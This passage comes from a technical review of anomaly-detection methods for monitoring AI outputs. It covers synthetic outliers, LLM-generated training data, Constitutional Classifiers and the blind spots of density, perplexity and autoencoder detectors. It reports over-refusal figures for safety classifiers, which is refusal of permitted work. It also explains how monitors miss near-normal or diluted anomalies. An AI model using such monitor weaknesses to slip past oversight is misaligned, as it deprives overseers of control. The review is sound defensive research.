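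| Known intents | Averages only | Sentences from other datasets only | Both | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.8 | 36.9 | 92.4 | 83.0 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 28.8 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| 75% | 80.4 | 48.3 | 86.3 | 83.1 |

The averages helped far more than the outside sentences, which fits the idea that anomalies close to the normal data teach a tighter boundary. But with 75% of intents known, averages alone did worse than the method that used no outliers, and only the combination of the two kinds of outlier beat it. One likely reason is that an average lies on the straight line between two normal points, so averages can fill the gaps between intents but can't go beyond the outer edge of the normal data. The outside sentences may have supplied some anomalies beyond that edge.

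With both kinds of outlier, the method beat the best alternative on all four collections. The margin was about 9 to 35 points with 25% of intents known, and about 3 to 10 points with 75% known. But unknown requests were very common in these tests, making up about four in five test requests in the 25% setting of CLINC150. F1 depends on this proportion, so a high score here doesn't mean most flags would be correct in a system where one output in 10,000 is unsafe.

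Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of averages in each batch. Results stayed similar over a wide range, but accuracy fell significantly at 5,000 averages for every 100 normal requests. They suggest that some averages fall within a known intent, so the classifier learns to reject normal requests. The ratio itself may also contribute. By the formula from Steinwart and colleagues, with 50 anomalies per normal example, the ideal classifier accepts an input only if the density of normal data there is at least 50 times the density of synthetic anomalies.

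### Replacing words and spotting the change

Manolache, Brad and Burceanu (2021), in *DATE*, perturb the words instead of the vectors. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of patterns, each a list of word positions. For one news collection, they used 50 patterns that each covered half the text.
2. Pick a pattern for each normal text and replace the words at those positions. The new words can be random, or a small language model can suggest plausible ones.
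3. Train a network to predict which words are replacements and which of the patterns produced the altered text.
4. To test a new text, leave it unchanged and average the network's probability that each word is original. Flag the text if the average is low.

For a text x with T words, the average in the last step is

(1/T) Σᵢ P(word i is original | x).

The network is never trained on real anomalies. If it trains on sports articles, it learns which words belong together in sports writing, so when given a political article, it predicts that many of the words are replacements. The word-by-word probabilities also show a reviewer where the problem might be. But because the score is an average, one bad word in a long reply barely changes it. Perplexity has the same weakness.

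Manolache and colleagues treated each topic in two text collections as normal in turn, and all other topics as anomalies. On the four topics of AG News, their detector had an average AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 84.0% for a one-class support vector machine (SVM). On discussion-group posts, grouped into six broad subjects, its AUROC ranged from 69.7% for science to 92.1% for computing and averaged about 83%, compared with about 72% for the one-class SVM. The competing detectors used older word embeddings, so the gap may not hold against a detector that uses a modern language model and is trained only on normal text.

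DATE also worked well with contaminated training data. When anomalies made up 10% of the supposedly normal articles, it still did slightly better than the earlier state-of-the-art method trained on clean data. This matters to developers who can't review every output they train on.

The random replacements worked at least as well as the plausible ones, with an AUROC of 90.0% against 89.3% and 89.8% for two sizes of generator. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between topics, but it supports the claim that crude anomalies can be enough, at least for detecting a change of topic. Unsafe replies, however, may be about the same topic as safe ones. The discussion-group test also removed punctuation, numbers and common short words. A monitor could hardly do the same, because removing them would probably delete "not" and would certainly delete the number of pills in a dose.

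### Mixing methods tested on images

Researchers developed several other methods for images or sensor data, and the results don't show whether these methods work on text. They do address the problem of catching near-OOD examples, which matters for text.

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested image classifiers on birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft, leaving some species or models out of training. At a 5% false positive rate, most existing detectors caught more than about 80% of images from a different domain (far-OOD), such as a butterfly shown to a bird classifier. On three of the four collections, every detector caught less than 30% of images from the held-out classes (near-OOD), such as new bird species. On these near-OOD images, outlier exposure didn't reliably beat a classifier trained only on normal data. In a plot of the classifier's internal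 features, the training outliers surrounded the far-OOD images but missed much of the region where the near-OOD images lay.

Their remedy, MixOE, fills this region by mixing a normal image x_in with an outlier x_out:

x̃ = λx_in + (1 − λ)x_out.

Here λ is the share of the normal image, not the weight in the outlier exposure loss. Another version cuts a patch from one image and pastes it into the other. The training target is also mixed, with a share λ going to the correct category and the rest spread evenly over all K categories. If the image is 70% normal and there are 100 species, the target probability for the correct one is 0.7 + 0.3/100 = 0.703. Confidence should then fall gradually as an input moves away from the normal data. Zhang and colleagues report that MixOE was consistently better than or competitive with earlier methods on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

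Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mix the classifier's logits, which are its raw category scores before it converts them into probabilities. If f now stands for these scores, the mixed score is

f̃ = λf(x_in) + (1 − λ)f(x_out).

On birds, at the mixing setting they focus on, mixing logits alone lowered the AUROC from MixOE's 99.3% to 97.6%. Adding a consistency term, ‖f̃ − f(x̃)‖, which penalises differences between the mixed scores and the scores for the mixed image, raised it to 99.8%. Adding the same term to ordinary MixOE also gave 99.8%, so the gain over MixOE seems to come from consistency, not from mixing logits. The classifier's accuracy on the known birds also fell, from 84.9% for plain MixOE to 81.5%. All these AUROCs are surprisingly high given how hard Zhang and colleagues found held-out species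 to detect, so small differences between them may not mean much.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) needs no outlier images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each normal category and samples points where the density is low. Zhang and colleagues object that the features may not be Gaussian, especially with many categories. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds that VOS puts its outliers too close to the normal data and is slow when there are many features.

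The thin-shell effect from the previous section helps explain why the samples stay so close. In that section's 1,024-feature example, even the most distant 1 in 10,000 samples from the Gaussian start only about 34.7 units from the centre, barely beyond the other normal points. A detector can learn a tight boundary from these samples, but they leave most of the space beyond it empty, and q is close to zero there.

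Liu and colleagues' own method, Feature Mixing, is for systems that combine two kinds of data, such as camera images and laser scans. It swaps N random features of one kind with N random features of the other. The new vector is at most √(2N) · δ from the original, where δ is the largest difference between any feature of one kind and any feature of the other. The number of swaps therefore limits how extreme the anomaly can be. Liu and colleagues also criticise simple averaging, because some averages fall among the normal data. Zhan and colleagues suspected the same problem in text.

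### One pair of support replies

The recipes produce very different anomalies from the same text. Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives correct replies to two customers. It tells one, who asked where her parcel is, "Your parcel left our warehouse on Monday and should arrive by Thursday." It tells the other, who asked about a lamp he returned, "I have refunded £20 to your card, and it should reach you within five days."

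| Change | Result | Is it a bad reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Splice the end of the second reply onto the first | "Your parcel left our warehouse on Monday, and it should reach you within five days." | Probably not |
| Give the second reply to the first customer | She asks about a parcel and learns of a £20 refund | Yes, but only the question reveals it |
| Replace a word at random | "Your parcel left our violin on Monday and should arrive by Thursday." | Yes, obviously |
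| Replace a word with a plausible one | "Your parcel left our depot on Monday and should arrive by Thursday." | Probably not |
| Replace a fact with a plausible one | "Your parcel left our warehouse on Monday and should arrive by Wednesday." | Yes, but only the delivery record reveals it |

If the developer labels all five results as anomalies, two of the labels are probably wrong. Normal data are common at those points, so p is high there and a few bad labels won't matter much, but many would teach the detector to reject ordinary replies. The swapped reply looks most like a real failure, since an assistant might well issue a refund that nobody requested, but the detector has to read the question as well as the answer to learn from it. The wrong delivery day is also realistic, but a detector that reads only the conversation can't learn to recognise it, because the sentence would be normal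 for another parcel. Trajectory Guard gives its detector more context by also checking an agent's plan against its task.

Averaging the two embeddings produces a new embedding but no text. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for delivery and one for refunds, with (0.9, 0.1) for the first reply and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), could be the embedding of a good reply about refunding a late parcel, or a point that no sentence produces. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, and there is no guarantee that any sentence matches a given average. A reviewer therefore can't read the averaged example and correct its label, as they could with a spliced reply.

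An average may also be too easy to spot. In the idealised cluster of 1,024 features, the equal average of two independent normal points is only about 22.6 units from the centre, while normal points are typically 30 or more units away. Even an average with 90% of its weight on one point is only about 29 units out. A classifier could reject most of these averages by their distance from the centre, without learning anything about deliveries or refunds. Zhan and colleagues' classifier did learn more than this, since it recognised many real requests with unknown intents. But those requests differed from the normal ones in what the user wanted, whereas a false promise about a parcel has the same subject as a true one.

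## The third view: have a language model write the bad examples

A language model can write false promises about parcels on request. A developer can ask for a thousand replies in which the shop's assistant announces a refund that nobody wanted, varying the products, customers and tone, and many will be realistic. Random word replacement mostly produces nonsense, and averaging embeddings produces no text. The request also specifies what is wrong with each reply, so the developer knows the label before the model writes the text.

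*Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) turns this argument into two requirements. A synthetic anomaly should look like the training data on the surface, and its meaning should place it in a new category. Text from an unrelated dataset fails the first requirement. Normal text with edited words or recombined parts can fail the second, because it may be odd without being about anything new. Text written by a language model may meet both, because the model's training covered many categories missing from the developer's data.

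Developers use language models to write unusual text to train a detector that separates familiar text from unfamiliar text. They also use the models to write text that breaks a written policy, along with harmless text on similar subjects, to train a guard model.

### Writing unusual text

Abbas and colleagues generate synthetic anomalies with Llama 3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta. For near-OOD anomalies, they show the model some normal examples in a single prompt and ask for text of a different kind. For instance, they show it public comments from news sites and ask for five film reviews. For far-OOD anomalies, they use two stages because normal examples would be poor guides to style. The model first writes ten maths questions or programming tasks from a description. In a second prompt, the researchers show it some of these and ask for five new ones with worked solutions. They then remove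 invalid, repetitive or low-quality text and anything far too long or short.

For the detector, they fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, to sort text into three classes. Two come from the original task, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and the third is for anomalies, as in Zhan and colleagues' classifier. They trained most of the detectors on about 6,000 examples, split roughly evenly between the classes.

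They tested nine pairs of normal data and anomalies. The table covers eight of them and gives FPR95, which here is the share of anomalies accepted as normal. "Harm set" is a subset of BeaverTails containing safe answers and answers that help with unethical but non-violent behaviour. The last column gives the best result from four scores computed from a classifier that never trained on anomalies.

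| Normal data | Anomalies | Trained on synthetic anomalies | Trained on real anomalies | Best score without anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| News comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 10.2% | 0.1% | 61.9% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 12.7% | 4.8% | 83.8% |
| Harm set | Maths problems | 0% | 0.2% | 24.5% |
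| Harm set | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Harm set | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 55.8% | 22.0% | 89.7% |
| Harm set | Discrimination and hate speech | 66.4% | 50.6% | 91.7% |

Synthetic anomalies worked perfectly on far-OOD data, but Python code and news comments are easy to tell apart. On the two pairs most relevant to safety, where both the normal data and the anomalies include harmful answers, more than half of the anomalies still went undetected. The task itself explains some of these misses. Even with training on real anomalies, 22.0% and 50.6% went undetected, and a BeaverTails prompt can involve several kinds of harm at once, which blurs the boundary between categories. Adding the extra class also made the model worse at telling acceptable answers from harmful ones, with accuracy falling from 83.5% to 68.9% on the pair with sexual content, drugs and weapons.

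The four comparison scores were designed for images and use a classifier's confidence or related quantities. They don't include perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours, so the last column is weak evidence against normal-only detectors in general.

A detector that misses an anomaly can still catch the harm, because it also classifies the text as acceptable or harmful. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 statements about minorities that their detector had mistaken for ordinary comments. They judged 102 of these to be toxic. The detector had labelled 77 of the 102 as toxic, so both checks missed only 25.

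The ninth pair involves a reward model, which scores a language model's replies during training. The one they chose picks the better reply 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% of the time in maths and coding. They left it unchanged and added a single layer that turns its features φ(x) into a probability that the input is OOD:

P(x is OOD) = σ(wᵀφ(x)).

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the weights w. The layer classified 94.8% of test inputs correctly when trained with synthetic maths and code as the anomalies, compared with 95.2% when trained with real maths and code. A developer could use the layer to ignore the reward model's scores on subjects where those scores are inaccurate.

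The generator doesn't have to be very large. When an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote the anomalies, the share of film reviews the detector missed rose from 10.2% to 13.6%, and the share of statements about minorities it missed rose from 12.7% to 18.8%.

### What the generator was told

In the prompts printed in their appendix, Abbas and colleagues named the kind of anomaly used in the test. They asked for film reviews when the test anomalies were film reviews, and for implicitly toxic texts about listed minority groups when the anomalies were statements about minorities. For BeaverTails, they named the held-out harms and gave typical topics for each. For maths, they even asked the model to put its final answer after four hash marks, which is the format of the test collection. The appendix shows no prompt for the reward model pair.

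These experiments therefore show that a language model can stand in for a missing dataset when the developer already knows what the dataset would contain, but not that the method can detect unforeseen harms. This is valuable when somebody has imagined a harm but nobody has examples of it. The BeaverTails results are more discouraging in this light, because the detector still missed over half of the anomalies even though the generator had been told what they would be about. The comparison scores didn't use that information.

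In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues tested a detector on a kind of anomaly that the generator had not written. They trained it on synthetic toxic statements and synthetic maths problems, then tested it on programming problems. It caught all of them at the usual threshold. But a worked maths solution is much more like code than like a news comment, so the detector had to generalise only a little.

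### Guessing the missing category

Xu and colleagues had earlier run a fairer test of foresight. They took four text collections (questions, news articles, tweets labelled by emotion, and sentences labelled by the relation between two named things), removed some categories from training and used the removed ones as anomalies. Their method has four steps:

1. Give GPT-3, a large language model, the list of known categories and ask it to continue the list. Do this several times and combine the answers.
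2. Delete the category that the test will use, if GPT-3 happened to guess it, and delete synonyms of the known categories.
3. Pick one of the remaining labels at random and ask a smaller model to write an example of it, after showing it one example from each known category. Repeat this to get 100,000 examples.
4. Train the classifier to be less confident on these examples than on normal ones.

For the last step, let c(x) be the highest probability that the classifier gives to any known category. Training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

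λ · average over pairs of max(0, c(x′) − c(x)),

where x is a normal example and x′ is a generated one. If c(x) = 0.7 and c(x′) = 0.9, the penalty for that pair is 0.2. If c(x′) = 0.6, there is no penalty. Outlier exposure is stricter, because it would keep pushing the generated example towards equal probabilities for every category.

The milder penalty helps because the generated text often doesn't match the request. When Xu and colleagues read a sample of the generated news articles, only 41% belonged to a new category, and about half belonged to a known one. With outlier exposure, the examples from known categories train the classifier to be less confident about ordinary text. On the smallest collection, this reduced accuracy on the known categories from 96.6% to 71.3%. With the milder penalty, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on every collection. So a developer can't assume that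 generated text matches its label, but a person can read it to check.

The next table shows how much each kind of training example helped. The AUROC is an average over the four collections, and every row except the first uses the milder penalty.

| Examples added to the normal data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 74.1% |
| Generated text, with no new category named | 77.9% |
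| Generated text from guessed categories | 79.4% |
| Generated text from the true missing category | 80.6% |
| Real text from the true missing category | 88.0% |

Telling the generator the right category added only 1.2 points, while replacing its text with real examples added another 7.4. This suggests that guessing the exact category matters less than writing examples that resemble real ones. But the guesses were often close to the right category. When the missing emotion was sadness, for example, the remaining labels included "despair" and "disappointment". A failure that nobody has thought of may have no similar label on the list.

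The average also obscures a failure on the relation sentences, where the full method had an AUROC of 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained this way might still misclassify outliers that a language model would not expect.

### Turning a written policy into training data

For the second job, the developer decides what counts as harmful and the language model writes the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. It covers harmful subjects, such as obtaining or producing restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products.

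A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests writes queries for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and changing the surrounding instructions, and they add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors. They then fine-tune one classifier to classify what users write and another to classify what the model writes.

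The output classifier has to work before the reply is complete. For a reply with tokens x₁, …, x_T and label y, the main part of its training loss is

Σₜ ℓ(y, P(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ)),

where ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. At every token, the classifier predicts whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if this probability gets too high. In a test on 10,000 outputs, it stopped too late in 1.17% of cases.

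The harmless rules were as important as the harmful ones. Adding examples written from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifier already had plenty of ordinary harmless text. Text about gardening, for example, probably does little to help a classifier distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry.

The guarded model refused more than 95% of a set of attempts to get around the safeguards with techniques absent from the classifiers' training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations and 23.7% to computing costs. False alarms were concentrated near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations and 26% of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry test. A much stricter prototype had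 refused about 44% of traffic. Paid participants tested that prototype for more than 3,000 estimated hours and found no single method that got it to answer all ten target questions in detail.

These are strong results, but the held-out attempts were new only in form, since they all pursued the same ten chosen questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers were not meant to generalise to other harms. The harmless part of the constitution includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as ransomware and Ponzi schemes, so the classifier is trained to accept them. A developer can add a new harm by changing the rules and generating more data, but someone has to think of that harm first.

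*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic data and changed the system around it. The new classifiers read each reply together with the request, which a monitor would also have to do to catch the unwanted refund in the earlier example. In human testing, this change roughly halved the rate at which participants found serious weaknesses, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only two cases.

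The new system also has two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a better classifier. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the guarded model has already computed. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

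The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. It uses 40 times less compute than the researchers' own single-stage classifier. That classifier used about 50% more compute than the older design, so the final system uses about 27 times less than the older design. In over 1,700 hours of testing, human testers found no method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

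A flag rate of 0.05% is low enough for a product, but most of the flags could still be wrong. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, and a system flagged 5 in 10,000, at most one in five flags would be correct.

### Larger policies and products without users

Other projects apply the same idea to many harms at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a policy with 46 files, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful file also covers legitimate uses close to the forbidden ones, and 17 of the files contain only harmless material. Some entries address a specific source of false alarms. For example, the rules on violence require examples of figurative language, such as "this homework is killing me", which isn't a threat. A list this long makes gaps less likely and lets developers check which subjects the training data cover.

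Generated examples may also differ from what users write. *Fence* (2026) describes a loop meant to reduce this difference. A language model writes examples, a second classifier tries to distinguish them from a small set of original ones, and an optimiser revises the prompt for the next round. If the classifier can no longer separate the two, the generated examples contain fewer obvious artefacts for a guard model to learn. The method needs some original data to imitate. *Backprompting* (2025) similarly generates text resembling real traffic to train a detector of health advice.

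Before a product launches, there may be no original data. Chua, Yee and Khoo address this case in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024). They wanted to detect off-topic requests, such as someone asking a bank's assistant for help with an essay. They described the problem to a language model, had it write a wide range of prompts, and trained a classifier on those prompts, without any user data. The classifier takes the developer's instructions to the assistant and the user's request as input, and predicts whether the request is relevant to those instructions.

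This is a clever choice, because the instructions define what is normal for each product and the developer doesn't have to list everything that isn't. Chua and colleagues report that their detectors beat simpler methods and also generalise to harmful prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. That is plausible when such a request is unrelated to the product, but a request for a dangerous dose of medicine is on topic for a pharmacy's assistant. The classifier also judges requests, so it can't detect when an assistant answers a reasonable question badly.

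### The case for a judge that needs no training

A language model that can write thousands of examples of a policy could instead read each conversation and apply the policy itself. The developer would then need no synthetic data or trained detector, so there would be no artefacts for a detector to learn and no wrong labels to correct. A change to the policy would take effect as soon as somebody edited the prompt. The model might also recognise harms that the policy only implies, because it can draw on general knowledge of the world.

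The prompt has to be much more specific than "flag anything harmful". *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that read a full policy document for every conversation, one for each category. The harassment document is over 300 lines long, and each rule in it is meant to settle a borderline case that would otherwise depend on how the judge interprets "harassment".

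That idea can be hard to override. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, learned better than those built from a model already trained to be harmless. They suspect that safety training gives a model its own standard of harm, so that it treats every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, when their policy restricts only chemical weapons. If so, a prompted judge could have the same problem, since developers normally use a safety-trained model as the judge.

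Sharma and colleagues also compared trained classifiers with prompted ones. The prompted classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the trained classifiers used. One answered immediately, another reasoned first, and a third had 32 labelled examples in its prompt. The trained classifiers stopped the most attempts, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. Adding examples improved the prompted classifier but lengthened its prompt, and it still did not match the smaller trained model. *Fence* similarly reports that small models trained on synthetic data outperformed simple prompts.

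This evidence is less decisive than it looks. Anthropic was testing its own method, and stronger models have come out since the 2024 ones it used. The basic prompt also gave the judge only two short criteria and some advice about disguised content, while the trained classifier had learned from examples covering dozens of permitted and restricted subjects. Neither comparison shows how well a current model would apply a 300-line policy.

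The cost argument is less likely to go out of date. A better model will judge more accurately, but a small trained classifier will usually remain cheaper to run on every exchange. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that exchanges averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, all of which a judge has to read. A judge that reasons before answering also has to write out its reasoning, and their reasoning judges wrote about 480 tokens per exchange.

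Speed matters most when the monitor has to stop a reply as it appears. A classifier that scores every token can do this, but a judge that reasons first would delay the reply. Delay matters much less for a monitor that reviews finished conversations or agent transcripts. Developers can also screen the traffic with a trained classifier that needs little compute, as in the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, so that a prompted judge processes perhaps a tenth of it. However, a new kind of failure would then never reach the judge if the classifier scored it as ordinary.

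## Whether reconstruction and other normal-only methods work on text and agent transcripts

A normal-only detector might catch a new kind of failure that a trained classifier scores as normal. But researchers have mostly studied these detectors on images, where they found two serious faults. Models that estimate probability can rate unfamiliar data as more likely than normal data, and autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies very well. Either fault could also occur with text and agent transcripts, and long documents pose another problem.

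### Foreign data that look more likely than normal data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models to estimate the density of image collections, then tested them on images from other collections. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags low density needs the house numbers to have the lower density.

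The table gives their results for Glow, a model that computes densities exactly. Results are in bits per dimension, and a lower number means the model assigns the images a higher likelihood.

| Normal data | New normal images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, it did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

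They attribute the gap partly to differences in how much each collection varies. Suppose the normal data have 1,024 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this Gaussian perfectly. Apart from a constant, its log density at a point z is −½ Σᵢ zᵢ². This averages −512 for normal data. For foreign data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages −128, so the foreign data look far more likely. Normal points fall in a thin shell around the centre, while the foreign points lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly notes that the fault appears particularly when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data.

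These experiments used only images, but one of the models, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens. It had the same fault, so predicting a sequence step by step does not prevent the fault by itself. The sentence "All tests passed" is easy to predict whether or not it is true. An assistant also tends to write text to which its own language model assigns high probability, so a similar model used as the detector may assign high probability to the assistant's bad replies. Perplexity can still work on text. Hendrycks and colleagues got fairly good results with it even before they added any outliers.

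One reply is to flag text that is unusually predictable as well as text that is unusually surprising. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a test of whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data. For text, let L(x) be the average of −log P over the tokens in x, and let H be the average of L over normal texts. The detector flags x if

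|L(x) − H| > ε.

If H is 2 and ε is 0.6, the test flags anything below 1.4 or above 2.6. It worked on several of the image pairs on which a simple density threshold had failed. It would also catch an assistant that repeats one phrase endlessly, but it can't catch an anomaly whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

### Why a perfect density model isn't enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models would not solve the problem, because a density depends on how somebody chose to represent the data. If f is a reversible change of representation, the new density in one dimension is

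p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose some feature x of a reply lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.4 for a reply with x = 0.2 and 1.6 for one with x = 0.8, so a density detector rates the first reply as more anomalous. If the developer records x⁴ instead, no information is lost, but each density is divided by the derivative, 4x³. The first reply's density becomes 0.4/0.032 = 12.5 and the second's becomes 1.6/2.048, or about 0.78, so the detector now rates the second reply as more anomalous. If the developer records x², the density is 1 everywhere and the detector can't distinguish between replies. A typicality test also fails in this case, because every reply is equally typical.

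Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a sound method should give the same answer in every reversible representation of the data. Density methods don't, so they rely on unstated assumptions about which representation is right. The ratio q(x)/p(x) from the earlier sections meets this standard, because a change of representation divides both densities at x by the same number. This supports using synthetic anomalies, which make the choice of q explicit, but it doesn't show how to choose a good q.

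The argument covers continuous data, so it applies more directly to embeddings than to perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities of discrete tokens. Rotating or stretching a whole set of embeddings divides every density by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. But two embedding models usually differ in more complicated ways and could rank the same replies differently, so a developer who picks an embedding model also picks a definition of "unusual". That definition may be a good one, since many embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, but only tests can show whether it works for detecting unsafe outputs.

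### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

The autoencoder in the earlier example rebuilt (50, 50) perfectly even though its normal data stopped at (10, 10). Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Some points arbitrarily far from the normal data have zero reconstruction error.

Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough outside the normal data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Sigmoid units level off at extreme inputs, which makes distant points harder to reconstruct. But in a test with two clusters of normal data, a sigmoid autoencoder reconstructed some points between the clusters better than it reconstructed many normal points.

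Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. They searched these two-number codes for regions with low reconstruction error and decoded a code from one such region into an image. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for a normal image was 1.61.

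Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary anomaly would go undetected, but an attacker could run the same search. Whether the failures appeared also depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and the number of passes through the training data. A developer who has only normal data can't tell from the reconstruction errors whether a particular autoencoder has this problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it. This is harder when the autoencoder reconstructs text embeddings, because the search returns embeddings, which people can't read, instead of text.

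*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways an autoencoder can fail when the normal data form several groups. If its bottleneck is loose, it can also reconstruct combinations of the groups that aren't normal. Tightening the bottleneck reduces this problem, but the autoencoder may then keep only what the groups share, so it reconstructs normal data badly and raises false alarms.

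Their remedy is to perturb normal examples. Let s be a normal example, s̃ a perturbed copy, ŝ the autoencoder's reconstruction of that copy, and d a measure of distance. They add this term to the usual training loss:

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)).

The first part of the loss pulls the reconstruction towards the original, and the second penalises it for staying close to the perturbed copy. If the copy is 2 units from the original and α = 1, an autoencoder that reproduces the copy exactly has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4, while one that restores the original has a loss of 0. After training, a damaged input should therefore have a large reconstruction error.

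They trained autoencoders on high-quality images and tested whether the error revealed damaged ones. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Damage | Number of tests | Ordinary autoencoder | Trained with perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 7 | 56.8% | 88.9% |
| Rain | 5 | 44.0% | 94.6% |
| Underwater distortion | 3 | 29.5% | 96.7% |
| All | 16 | 50.4% | 92.9% |

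The ordinary autoencoder did no better than guessing overall. A variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed code during training, did even worse on blur, with an AUROC of 13.3%. It rebuilt strongly blurred images better than clean ones, perhaps because blur removes detail. The training perturbations included blur and noise but not rain or underwater distortion, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of damage.

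The improvement was much smaller when the anomalies differed in content. On the handwritten digits, adding perturbed copies raised the AUROC of an otherwise identical autoencoder from 89.3% to 89.7%, and several further changes raised it to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, with one kind of object as normal and the others as anomalies, the full method reached 71.7%, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method. A fluent lie differs from an honest reply in content, so the large gains on damaged images may not carry over to detecting lies. The perturbed copies are synthetic anomalies in the sense used here, although Yamaç and colleagues present the method as needing no anomaly examples. Their best evidence for reconstruction therefore also supports combining it with synthetic anomalies.

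### A few bad words in a long reply

Perplexity can hide a short anomaly in a long text, as an earlier example showed. Suppose a language model gives each token in a 200-token reply a cost, −log P, of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Five of the tokens are then replaced by anomalous ones that cost 8 nats each. The average becomes

(195 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 200 = 2.15.

If the averages of normal replies follow a bell curve around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, this reply is only half a standard deviation above the mean. About 31% of normal replies would score higher.

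The detector could use the highest token surprisal (negative log probability) instead, but normal text also contains surprising tokens, such as names and numbers. If surprisal in normal text follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 nats, about 1.8% of tokens exceed 8 nats. A normal 200-token reply then contains three or four such tokens on average, so anomalous tokens with similar surprisal wouldn't stand out.

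A better score is the highest average over any short window of tokens. If the five anomalous tokens are next to each other, a window of five has an average of 8. If token values are also independent, only about 1.7 in 100,000 normal windows would average that much, so no more than about 0.3% of normal 200-token replies would contain one. But if the anomalous tokens are far apart, a window contains only one of them and averages 3.2, which about 10% of normal windows exceed.

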